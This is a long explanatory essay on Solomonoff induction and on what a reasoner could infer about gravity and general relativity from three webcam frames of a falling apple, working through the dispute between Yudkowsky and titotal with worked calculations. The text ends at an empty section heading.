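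A flaw in a sensor can be useful if the learner understands it. Lenses blur different wavelengths by different amounts, so two surfaces with the same colour but different spectra can leave slightly different blurs in a photograph. Fu and colleagues found that this improved the reconstruction of spectra in some conditions, provided that they modelled the lens accurately. Their result gives some support to Marcello, the commenter who hoped to learn a lamp's composition from a video of a falling rock. But a reasoner with no information about the lens would have to work out both the lens and the lamp from the same picture.

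With a well-understood instrument, one measurement can be decisive. The speed of 'Oumuamua gave Gerard only a rough idea of how fast interstellar visitors usually travel, but it settled that 'Oumuamua was one of them. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object needs a speed of 42.1 km/s to escape the Sun's gravity. One that will still be moving at 26.4 km/s when it is far away must pass that distance at

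√(42.1² + 26.4²) ≈ 49.7 km/s

That is 7.6 km/s more than it needs to escape the Sun, so it can't have been orbiting the Sun. Astronomers could conclude this because they already knew the Sun's mass, the positions of the background stars and the times of their exposures. They also knew where the planets had been, which mattered because a close pass by Jupiter can speed up a comet.

Even if the measured speed had a standard error of 0.5 km/s, the excess over escape speed would be 15 times as large. If the errors followed a bell curve exactly, that would be more than 160 bits of evidence against an object that was only just escaping. But a mistake in the software or the star catalogue is far more probable than so large a random error. If one such measurement in a million goes wrong in a way that produces a false excess of this size, the reading provides at most about 20 bits. Quoting the speed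 to more decimal places would not raise that limit, but checking the instrument and the calculation can.

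## What would a reasoner with unlimited computing power conclude?

A sensor limits how much information a record contains about the world, and someone studying the record may miss much of that information. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that would miss no pattern a computer program could express. No computer can carry out this method, but it shows how much a reasoner with unlimited computing power could infer and what the reasoner would still have to assume.

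### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff induction the data are a string of binary digits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that a chosen computer can run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in binary digits.
2. Delete every program whose output contradicts the data.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1.
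4. Divide each sum by the total of the two to get the probability of that digit.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. Each extra digit halves the weight, so a program ten digits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no complete program is the beginning of a longer one.

Suppose that a toy computer has only these four programs:

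| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 5 | 1/32 | 00000… |
| Repeat 01 | 7 | 1/128 | 01010… |
| Repeat 011 | 8 | 1/256 | 01101… |
| Repeat 01011 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 01011… |

The first digit is 0, which all four programs print. Their weights, in units of 1/1,024, are 32, 8, 4 and 1. Only the first program prints 0 again as the second digit, so the reasoner gives 0 a probability of 32/45, or 71%. The second digit is 1, which eliminates the first program. The third is 0, which eliminates "repeat 011". The fourth is 1, which both remaining programs print. For the fifth digit, "repeat 01" prints 0 and "repeat 01011" prints 1. "Repeat 01" has eight times the weight, so the reasoner gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

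A real computer would also have programs that store the data as a list, print it and then do something else. Such a program can fit any data perfectly. Suppose it needs ten digits of instructions plus at least one digit for each digit in the list. To store 0101 it must be at least 14 digits long, which is at least seven bits longer than "repeat 01". After a hundred alternating digits the difference is at least 103 bits, because only the list has to grow with the data. The storing programs are also useless for prediction, since for each one that continues with 0 there is another of about the same length that continues with 1. But seven bits is a modest penalty, so these programs have much more weight relative to "repeat 01" when the record is short.

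The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating digits has low complexity, but most strings of that length do not, because they far outnumber the short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself. For a typical string of coin tosses, the shortest program has to store the data and is about as long as the string, so the reasoner's predictions stay close to one half.

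Hypotheses can also involve chance. A program may compute a probability for each possible next digit instead of printing a single digit. The reasoner then multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. This is Bayes' rule again, and deleting a program is the special case in which that probability was zero.

### A limit on the total error

Suppose the data come from a process, possibly random, that a computer could simulate. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes the process's probabilities. Solomonoff's mixture of programs gives that program a starting weight of 2^(−K), so the mixture assigns every possible record at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process assigns it.

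The loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true process by at most K bits, however long the record is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves this for mixtures in general, with log₂(1/w) in place of K for a hypothesis of weight w. The result also holds when the mixture is compared with any computable prediction method, even if the data don't come from a computable process, which is reassuring because nobody knows whether nature is computable.

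Solomonoff's own bound concerns squared errors. Let p be the true probability that the next digit is 1, and q the probability that the mixture gives it. The expected excess charge for one prediction is at least (2/ln 2) × (p − q)² bits. Adding up over all predictions gives

expected sum of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

For a process with a program of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the sum is at most about 2,773, even if the data never end. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) concludes that the error must fall very rapidly as the data accumulate. Errors must become rare over a long enough record, but the bound limits only their total, not when they occur. If a process prints a million zeros and then starts on something new, the reasoner may predict the zeros almost perfectly and then do badly.

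If the one-kilobyte process involves no chance, the reasoner can give the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most 8,000 times, a tiny fraction of the 6.3 million digits in a 512 × 512 colour picture. For a record of fewer than 8,000 digits, however, the bound is uninformative, because someone who gave every digit a probability of one half would stay within it without learning anything. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly describes the result as justifying the method for *long* sequences of low complexity.

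A reasoner that already has some data wants to know how much prediction error is still to come. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* proves bounds on this error based roughly on the complexity of the process *given* the data, with extra terms. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the process when given the data as input.

None of these results guarantees that the reasoner finds the true theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the reasoner can predict well without finding it. If two programs describe different worlds but print the same digits forever, their relative weights never change, so the shorter one keeps the greater weight whether or not it is true.

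### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a program that prints zeros for ever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. In Python, a common programming language, the first is shorter. But someone could design a "gruesome" computer that has a basic command for printing ten zeros and then ones, and needs a longer program to print zeros for ever.

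Suppose the program for zeros for ever is 5 digits long on an ordinary computer and the program for the switch to ones is 15, and that these lengths are reversed on the gruesome computer. After ten zeros, a reasoner using the ordinary computer gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of zeros for ever over the switch to ones. A reasoner using the gruesome computer gives 1,024 to 1 against. Both follow the procedure correctly, so Solomonoff induction gives no reason to prefer green to grue until the reasoner has chosen a computer.

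The usual reply is that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulates. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing the computer changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant. If two reasoners using different computers have seen ten zeros and an eleventh arrives, both rule out the program that switches after ten. With enough data, they will almost certainly come to agree.

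Sterkenburg shows that this implies little about any particular record. If someone chooses two computers first and then collects more and more data, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks toward zero. But if the data come first, someone can choose computers that make the difference as large as they like. For any photograph, there is a computer with a one-digit command that prints that photograph and then whatever the designer wants. A reasoner who used this computer and then saw the photograph would be almost certain of the designer's continuation.

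Nobody would choose that computer without having seen the photograph, but the choice between ordinary computers can matter too. Suppose that translating between two reasonable computers takes 1,000 bits. That is tiny compared with a picture of 6.3 million digits, but it could reverse the ranking of almost any two theories that fit the picture equally well. Sterkenburg notes that any argument that some computers are more natural than others would have to go beyond Solomonoff's theory, whose guarantees hold for all of them.

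### The price of a camera

A hypothesis that explains a webcam's data needs much more than a law of gravity. It also needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies how the world it describes produces the learner's own data. The rule has to pick out one camera in that world and turn what happens at that camera into the digits of a file.

Readers who replied to titotal's essay disagreed about whether one image would be enough to infer the laws of physics. One proposed judging a superintelligence by Solomonoff's standard, and guessed that general relativity or the quantum theory of particles would take less than a kilobyte of code. An image supplies a couple of megabytes, which seemed more than enough. Another replied that the laws are the shorter part of the theory. To arrive at Newtonian gravity, the reasoner must also infer that a camera is taking a picture on a planet of the Earth's size that has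 apples. Solomonoff's standard counts each digit of this "bridge rule", which connects the laws to the image, the same as a digit of the laws. This reader therefore expected it to favor a false theory with more complicated laws than Newton's but a simpler bridge rule.

The first reader then allowed a megabyte for the bridge rules and thought that a gigabyte of video might be enough data. This concedes a lot, because an uncompressed 512 × 512 picture takes 786,432 bytes, less than the megabyte allowed for the bridge rules. A gigabyte would hold about 1,270 such pictures, or about 40 seconds of video.

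The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had earlier given the problem a precise form. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposed choosing the theory with the smallest total of

length of the laws + length of the bridge rule + length of the corrections

The laws include the starting state of the universe, and the corrections are a table of the digits that the theory gets wrong. His example is the dispute between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. Astronomers record where planets appear from the Earth, so a Sun-centred theory needs a longer bridge rule to convert its positions into theirs. It is still the better theory if its simpler laws and smaller errors shorten the total description by more than the longer bridge rule adds.

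The same sum is large for a theory whose laws are short but leave too much for the bridge rule to specify. For example, writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces an endless string that contains every finite string, including a full description of our universe if that description is finite. A tiny program can print this string. But it can't be used for prediction until the bridge rule specifies where in the string our universe is, which takes about as many digits as describing the universe directly.

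Hutter guessed that a program for the known laws of particles and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth as long. Even that would be twice the kilobyte the first reader allowed. He estimated that locating an observer takes only about 111 bits, with 75 to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. The program doesn't have to describe planets or apples, because they form when the computer runs the laws, and Solomonoff's weights don't depend on running time. This weakens the second reader's argument considerably.

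The 111-bit count leaves out chance and the camera, so it doesn't refute that claim. If quantum events are random, the laws give only probabilities for which planets form and which apples grow. A hypothesis then needs extra bits to specify every chance outcome that affects the picture. It also needs bits to specify which physical states of the camera count as the digits of the file, and in what order.

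In a cruder rival hypothesis, the world is a flat picture and a red patch slides down it with constant acceleration. This hypothesis hardly needs a bridge rule. It stores the first frame in compressed form and computes most of the next two. Suppose the compressed frame takes 100,000 bytes, or 800,000 bits. The physical hypothesis has to produce the same frame from laws, a location and chance events, and it is shorter overall only if this saves more bits than the laws and the bridge rule take. On Hutter's guesses, the laws alone take between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, which is 2% to 20% of the frame. Physics implies a lot about how light falls on round objects, but the crude hypothesis can include a short shading rule without the rest of physics.

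To settle the dispute, someone would have to choose a computer and some actual frames, write the shortest programs they could for the laws and the bridge rule, and count the digits of the frames that these programs left unexplained. They would then do the same for the cruder rivals. Each program would give only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, because no general method can establish that a shorter program doesn't exist. No present computer could run the laws from the big bang to an apple, either. The first reader suggested a similar calculation but thought it would take too much effort. For a few frames, the crude rival seems more likely to win. Its advantage should shrink as the video becomes longer and more varied, because the laws have to be written only once.

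### Why no computer can do this

To compute the weights exactly, the reasoner must know which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no procedure can identify all of them. The reasoner would therefore have to complete infinitely many steps, which a faster computer still could not do.

The difficulty extends beyond Solomonoff's method. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticising Carnap's work on induction, showed that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable string. In Neth's version of the construction, the string starts with 0. If the method then gives a probability below one half that the next digit is 1, the next digit is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Repeating this step for ever produces a string on which the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. Yet a program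 can print the whole string by running the method and applying this rule to each prediction.

The string that defeats a method may be very simple. After *n* ones in *N* digits, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that the next digit is 1. After an opening 0, that probability is 1/3, so the next digit in the string is 1. The probability is then 1/2, so the next digit is 0, and then 2/5, so the next is 1. The string that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 010101…. A better method would learn to alternate, but some other string would defeat it. Solomonoff's ideal can learn every computable pattern only because it isn't computable itself.

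Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer that a computer can approximate it by running more programs for longer. As it does, the approximate weights only rise towards their true values. But a prediction is a ratio of weights, so its approximation can move away from the true value before returning. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who wants a prediction must stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction applies to it.

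Neth argues that this answer also undermines the usual reply about the choice of computer. Ideal reasoners with different computers come to agree because they all give some weight to every computable pattern. Each computable approximation assigns zero probability to at least one such pattern, and two approximations may rule out different ones. They can then disagree forever, and shared data may even increase their disagreement. A defender could say that the approximations are only tools for estimating her real probabilities, which are uncomputable. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner could have such probabilities. An unlimited reasoner would escape the dilemma, but we could infer little from its success about a machine that someone could build.

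### What does simplicity contribute?

Sterkenburg questions the common view that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve preference. The guarantee of good prediction comes from giving *some* weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and many ways of assigning weights do that. Someone could multiply the weight of a grue-like program by a thousand, reduce the other weights to compensate, and still have a finite limit on the total error. He also shows that the same family of predictors has other mathematical descriptions that don't link short programs to high probability.

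Some bias towards short programs is unavoidable. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above, and nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. But the reasoner can still rank the short programs in any order, and after a single observation that order can determine the prediction.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction, which even a limited reasoner could try to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that *any* computable method counts as an approximation to it on some suitably designed computer, so the advice to approximate it means little more than "consider as many hypotheses as possible." This criticism seems too harsh when the reasoner has already settled on an ordinary programming language, but he is right that the result then depends heavily on the choice of language.

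*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses an earlier version of Sterkenburg's criticism and concludes that the philosophical question is still open. It finds that neural networks, the learning programs behind most current AI, resemble Solomonoff induction in that both allow all hypotheses in principle but strongly prefer simple ones. Sterkenburg answers that the networks' preference matches a particular method of compressing data, and that one still has to ask which kinds of data it suits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that "simplicity" is vague and has no clear bearing on how to make decisions.

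Sterkenburg does defend a preference for simplicity on other grounds. His argument in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies to classes of hypotheses, not to single ones, and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. The basic idea is that a bad hypothesis is less likely to fit the data by luck if the learner has fewer hypotheses to choose from. In the simplest case, with M hypotheses and *n* independent examples, the chance that any hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits every example is at most

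M × (1 − ε)^n

With eight hypotheses, an error rate of 10% and 50 examples, the formula gives about 4%. With a million hypotheses, the learner needs about 160 examples for the same assurance. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the defence to regularization, the common practice of accepting a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. But these assurances need many examples. With eight hypotheses and one example, the formula gives 7.2, which provides no assurance because no probability exceeds 1.

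## Could three frames of a falling apple suggest general relativity?

No amount of computing power can help a reasoner choose between two theories of gravity that predict the same pictures. So what a superintelligence could conclude from Yudkowsky's three webcam frames depends on how precisely the frames show the apple's fall and how much the theories' predictions for it differ.

### What do the frames measure?

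If the apple has fallen distances y₁, y₂ and y₃ in successive frames a time τ apart, the formula used for the story's three grids gives its acceleration as

(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/τ²

At 30 frames a second, τ is 1/30 of a second. If the apple accelerates at 9.8 m/s², the top line equals 9.8/900 metres, or about 11 millimetres, which is the only information about gravity in the apple's motion.

Suppose that each position has an independent error of typical size σ. The squared error of the top line is then σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ² (the middle position counts four times because the formula doubles it), so the typical error in the acceleration is

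√6 × σ/τ²

With σ = 1 mm, the reasoner estimates an acceleration of 9.8 ± 2.2 m/s². This distinguishes the Earth's gravity from the Moon's (1.6 m/s²) but not from Venus's (8.9 m/s²).

An error of one millimetre is optimistic for a human observer. In *The falling chain of Hopkins, Tait, Steele and Cayley*, two people independently read positions from 30-frame-a-second camcorder footage, and both put their uncertainty at 4 mm. With that error, three successive frames would give 9.8 ± 8.8 m/s², which barely shows that the object was accelerating. The experimenters got a much more precise figure, 9.82 ± 0.03 m/s², by fitting their falls frame by frame.

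Widely spaced frames give a more precise acceleration than close ones, because the error is inversely proportional to τ². Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026), in *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, filmed ten drops of a ball through two metres at 120 frames a second, then discarded frames to imitate slower cameras. At 30 frames a second, their estimates averaged 9.79 m/s², with a spread of 0.38. At 10 frames a second, with only six or seven frames per fall, the spread was 0.34. Three frames taken 0.3 seconds apart, with errors of 1 mm, would give the acceleration to within about 0.03 m/s². Yudkowsky doesn't specify a frame rate, so his superintelligence's frames might be further apart than those from a typical webcam. It could also use all of the apple's pixels to locate it more precisely. If that reduced σ to a hundredth of a millimetre, the error would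 be about 0.02 m/s² even at 30 frames a second.

However, more precision would not show whether the acceleration is constant. Some parabola passes through any three positions at three different times, so three frames fit constant acceleration no matter how the apple moved, and a fourth is needed to test Galileo's law.

The reasoner also needs to know the scale. As Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues explain in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025), a single camera gives no absolute size, and a frame rate gives no absolute time. An apple twice as wide, twice as far away and accelerating twice as fast would produce the same pictures. Someone who knows how big apples are can work out the scale. Without that knowledge, the reasoner can measure the acceleration only in pixels per frame per frame.

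### How much do the theories disagree?

In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth. At the surface, the acceleration g falls by 2g/R per metre of height, where R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 million metres. That is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ m/s² per metre. A reasoner measuring g at two heights a metre apart, using three frames per recording with errors of 1 mm, would need about a trillion recordings at each height to reduce the error to the size of the difference.

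All that averaging would not remove a constant error. When Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo measured g with a pendulum, their eight results differed from one another by only about 0.03 m/s², but their average was 9.93 m/s², which is 0.12 above the accepted value.

The difference between Newton and Einstein is smaller still. At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections to gravity are of relative size

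gR/c² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where c is the speed of light. Applied to the 11 millimetres, this is about 8 × 10⁻¹² metres, a small fraction of the width of an atom. If position errors follow a bell curve and are typically 1 mm, the frames provide on average about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits of evidence between the theories. The same frames provide about 14 bits in favour of an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² over no acceleration at all.

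Even that tiny figure is too high, because it assumes that the reasoner knows the Earth's mass exactly. A Newtonian who doesn't know it exactly could match Einstein's prediction by changing the assumed mass by less than one part in a billion. The apple's motion therefore doesn't change the prior odds between the two theories.

### titotal's objections

titotal argued that the frames give little reason to think even of Newton's gravity, let alone Einstein's. Newton's law makes all bodies attract one another, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly draw together. He considered apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart. The force between them is

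6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 1.2 days rather than the five he gives. His conclusion still holds, because each apple would move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds, and he estimates that a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it.

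He goes further and treats the absence of visible attraction as evidence against Newton. It counts against Newton only if the reasoner expected the attraction to be strong. Three frames with millimetre errors rule out an attraction roughly a hundred billion times stronger than the real one, but they provide very little evidence about anything weaker.

titotal also lists simpler explanations of the fall. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with the same constant force, or objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is some 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. One reader replied that any sensible reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture. Besides, a large number need not be expensive to describe. For a reasoner that measures simplicity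 by program length, giving the Earth's mass to the nearest power of ten takes only a few bits more than giving the apple's. The penalty for a hidden planet is therefore smaller than titotal implies, though nothing in the apple's motion repays it.

Under Newton's law, the force also falls off as the square of the distance, which can't be tested from the frames. A reader answered that this is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading evenly from a point covers spheres whose area grows with the square of their radius. titotal granted the guess was worth considering but asked what in the frames suggested that gravity varied with distance at all. Going by the arithmetic above, the frames contain no evidence that it does.

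He has a similar reply to the claim that one frame of bent grass might be enough, which is that nobody told the reasoner how heavy or stiff the grass is. The physics of beams supports him. If a thin, level strip of length L and thickness h is fixed at one end, its tip droops by about

1.5 × ρgL⁴/(Eh²)

where ρ is its density and E its stiffness. A picture may show the droop and the shape of the strip, but strips with twice the stiffness in twice the gravity would look the same. An accelerating spaceship would bend them in the same way too, and real grass may simply have grown curved.

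Finally, titotal notes that the evidence for general relativity came from astronomy. He puts the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) gives the modern figure as 43 and says Urbain Le Verrier announced the discovery in 1859. His argument holds with either figure, since the drift is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit and no video of an apple could show it.

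### Does equal fall suggest a geometric theory?

A better case for Yudkowsky's claim starts from the fact that bodies of every material fall alike when only gravity acts on them. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force on a body is proportional to its mass, and so is its resistance to acceleration. The mass cancels, but the theory doesn't explain why the same quantity determines both. If a falling body's path depends only on where it starts and how fast it is moving, the path may be a feature of space and time rather than of the body. According to MathPages' *Controversies Over the Equivalence Principle*, Einstein linked equal fall to accelerating frames of reference in autobiographical notes he wrote in 1949. He thought a room accelerating through empty space was equivalent to a room at rest in a gravitational field. The idea behind titotal's spaceship, a rival to Newton's explanation,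 therefore also helped lead to Einstein's.

However, a video of one apple can't show that different bodies fall alike. If the webcam had also recorded a steel ball, comparing the two accelerations would give a difference of 0 ± 3.1 m/s², so the ball could be falling a third faster than the apple without the reasoner noticing. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe a better test, which doesn't require a known scale. If someone drops two balls at once from heights h₁ and h₂, and they land after times t₁ and t₂, then

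t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

The strength of gravity and the units of length and time all cancel. But the camera has to record both landings, which would usually take many more than three frames at webcam speed.

Even a reasoner who knew that all objects fall at the same rate would have several geometric theories to choose from. In the 1920s, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote Newton's theory of gravity as a theory of curved spacetime. *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014) explains that in this version matter curves spacetime, and bodies affected only by gravity follow the straightest available paths. An apple falls just as it does in the ordinary version. *Classical General Relativity* concludes that some features people once thought unique to Einstein's theory, including gravity as curvature, do not distinguish it from Newton's.

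To get from Cartan's version to general relativity, a reasoner still needs a finite limit on speed. *Newtonian Relativity, Gravity, and Cosmology* says that someone who starts from Cartan's version, and replaces the rules by which Newtonian observers compare their measurements with those of special relativity, in which the speed of light is the same for all observers, arrives "at the doorstep of general relativity". A commenter on *That Alien Message* pointed out that a few natural symmetry assumptions lead either to the Newtonian rules, which have no finite speed limit, or to the relativistic ones, which do. A reasoner who got that far would have good reason to consider both. The webcam frames wouldn't show which is right, because light travels 10,000 kilometres between frames and so appears to arrive instantly.

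Adding the speed limit doesn't single out Einstein's theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory that was consistent with special relativity and described gravity with a single number at each point of spacetime. *On the emergence of Lorentzian signature and scalar gravity* (2008) recounts that Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed how to put this theory into purely geometric form too. Observations rule out Nordström's theory, but Deruelle (2011), in *Nordström's scalar theory of gravity and the equivalence principle*, notes that it is the only theory besides general relativity in which even the energy of a body's own gravity falls like everything else.

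| Theory | Apple's motion across three frames (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) | Mercury's extra drift per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's, in either form | 11 mm | None | About 0.9 arcseconds, if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström's | 11 mm | Wrong size and direction | None |
| General relativity | 11 mm | 43 arcseconds | 1.75 arcseconds |

A preference for simplicity might have favoured the wrong theory. *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) reports that in January 1914 Einstein had confidence in his own theory but considered Nordström's more natural. His theory was then an earlier attempt, which gave Mercury a drift of 18 arcseconds instead of 43. He expected the bending of light to decide between the two. The 1919 eclipse observations did, and *Experimental Tests of General Relativity* (2008) notes that they showed twice the bending that Newtonian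 arguments predicted. The effect is far too small to detect indoors, because light crosses a three-metre room in ten nanoseconds and would fall less than the width of a proton in that time.

Some of titotal's readers thought that a superintelligence might find general relativity at least as simple as Newton's gravity, because its basic equation is short and someone who had spent lifetimes on curved geometry wouldn't regard flat space as the default. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating an apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. A reader objected that this confuses laws that are simple to state with laws that are quick to compute, which seems right. titotal then granted that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows everything Einstein knew about electricity, magnetism and light,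 but doubted that it would be the simplest for someone who had only three pictures.

### Can light reveal more than the fall?

Several readers thought titotal had focused on the wrong part of the picture. The apple's motion gives only three positions, while the frames record the light as millions of numbers. They proposed that a reasoner could work out the three-dimensional scene, then the lens, then the spectrum of the light, and from there the laws of electromagnetism and relativity. A critic objected that these readers already knew modern physics and chose each step because they knew where it led. We can judge how far this objection holds by asking, at each step, whether the pictures alone would give a reasoner grounds to prefer the right hypothesis over its rivals.

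There is a good case that the frames could reveal three dimensions. titotal himself suggests that two frames could show depth if the apple turned a little between them. A mark at the centre of a turning ball moves fastest across the picture, a mark 60 degrees to the side moves half as fast, and marks disappear at one edge while others appear at the opposite edge. Treating the apple as a solid ball predicts all of this with a few numbers, whereas treating it as a flat red patch requires a separate correction for each mark. Shading may also reveal depth in a single frame. One reader pointed out that a simple program for drawing three-dimensional scenes takes only 35 lines of code and uses geometry, not physics. Yudkowsky argued that mathematicians who had never seen a projection would still invent the idea. Knowing the answer may speed up the search, but the pictures would support the three-dimensional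 explanation however someone found it.

The blur at a shadow's edge can show how wide the light source looks, but not its actual size or distance. The Sun looks about half a degree wide, so an apple a metre from the surface behind it casts a shadow with a blurred edge about nine millimetres wide. A ten-centimetre lamp eleven metres away would produce the same blur. The reasoner could distinguish them by comparing the shadows of several objects, which are parallel if the source is very distant.

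The pictures also contain evidence about the lens. Straight edges bow near the corners, and the red and blue images differ slightly in size because glass bends the colours by different amounts. A reasoner that enlarged one colour channel slightly would find that it matched the others better, and could conclude that all three record the same scene through something that affects them differently. But the critic asked how it would know what shape the edges ought to be. If one simple correction straightened many edges, that would be good evidence that the lens had bent them, but a single apple against a plain wall would provide hardly any.

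The argument fails at the step of inferring the light's spectrum from the three colour channels. Hot objects such as the Sun emit light in a characteristic pattern that depends on their temperature, and readers hoped the channels would reveal this pattern. But the number recorded for each channel depends on the lamp, the surface and the camera's filter together. If the lamp were twice as strong in red and every surface reflected half as much red, all the numbers would stay the same, however many pixels there were. A shiny spot on the apple may show the lamp's colour more directly, but the filter's sensitivity remains unknown. titotal adds that the formula for this pattern involves temperature, which the reasoner has no reason to have thought of.

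Later steps depend even more on theory. A commenter on *That Alien Message* suggested using the blue of the sky, heat ripples and the angle at which water droplets meet a surface, and described the list as undergraduate work. The commenter thought a reasoner could use the physics of heat to derive that classical physics fails to describe hot objects, and so get a hint of quantum theory. Each derivation may be sound, but three ordinary frames would rarely provide enough evidence to correct a mistake. The commenter admitted that the hardest problems would be finding out what things are made of and what values the constants of nature have.

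### The pictures were not photographs

titotal included one picture of an apple and one of grass in his essay and invited readers to look for general relativity in them. Near the end he revealed that both were computer-generated, and that the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. He argued that a reasoner must also consider the possibility that its own world is a simulation, whose makers would probably have programmed only the simplest rules they needed. A commenter added that the picture might equally come from an animation that followed no physics at all.

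The disclosure shows that a convincing picture of an apple need not come from a world with the right laws. The pictures may still contain information about gravity, because artists who draw drooping grass have seen real grass droop. One reader argued that a rendered apple is also evidence of a maker, and of a world in which such makers can live. That is true, but it makes the inference longer, because the reasoner would have to work out the maker's world from the artwork.

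Videos can mislead in the same way. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave several 2025 AI video generators a picture of a ball about to fall and asked them to continue it. The average acceleration for each generator was between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s², and slowing or speeding up the videos didn't make the results consistent. When two balls started at different heights, the higher one often fell less distance in the same time. A reasoner who trusted such a video could infer a law in which the rate of fall depends on the starting height.

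Real frames would contain information about motion that titotal's pictures may lack. A moving apple leaves a blur whose length depends on its speed and the exposure time. Many webcams also read a frame row by row, so one frame samples a falling apple's position at many moments, and the apple appears slightly stretched or squashed. These effects could improve the measurement of g and perhaps allow a first test of whether it is constant, but neither would make an effect of 8 × 10⁻¹² metres visible.

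### Considering, favouring and using the theory

Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible if it means only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis. A reasoner with enough mathematics could reach the theory by supposing that gravity is curvature and that there is a finite top speed, and neither supposition requires a long search. titotal dismisses this reading because writing down an equation isn't the same as deducing it. But a short list of serious candidates is more useful than an equation produced at random. The frames show that something accelerates, which may direct attention to theories of motion, but they contribute little to the list because a reasoner could have thought of the candidates without them.

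Nobody has tested whether three frames would be enough. A commenter on *That Alien Message* proposed giving them to a limited version of Solomonoff's method, but doubted that it would produce anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that any AI capable of this would be too dangerous to experiment with unless someone had already made it safe.

There is much less support for the claim that the superintelligence would judge general relativity more likely than nearly all its rivals. Newton's, Nordström's and Einstein's theories, and a plain constant force, all fit the frames equally well, so the ranking depends on the prior. The best defence of the claim is that the apple itself is evidence. One reader argued that a world of pure Newtonian mechanics couldn't contain apples, and that a reasoner able to simulate many possible worlds would favour simple laws that produce life. This is a strong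 argument for quantum theory, which chemistry requires, but a weaker one for general relativity, because Newton's gravity can also hold stars and planets together. The reasoner would also need enormous computing power and a bridge rule to connect each simulated world to the webcam.

The claim fails if it means that the superintelligence would know the theory well enough to use it. Consider the satellite clocks again. Because gravity is weaker at a distance r from the Earth's centre than at the surface, a clock there runs faster by a fraction

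(gR/c²) × (1 − R/r)

For a navigation satellite 26,600 kilometres from the centre, this comes to about 46 microseconds a day, before allowing for the satellite's speed. Light travels nearly 14 kilometres in that time. To calculate the correction, the reasoner needs g, the Earth's radius and the speed of light. Three frames could give it a rough value of g if it knew the scale, but not the other two.

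## What can reasoners with limited computing power extract from unfamiliar data?

The three frames of the apple lacked the evidence to favour Einstein's theory. Some other files contain all the evidence a reasoner needs, but calculating an answer from it could take far longer than the age of the universe.

### A short key and a long file

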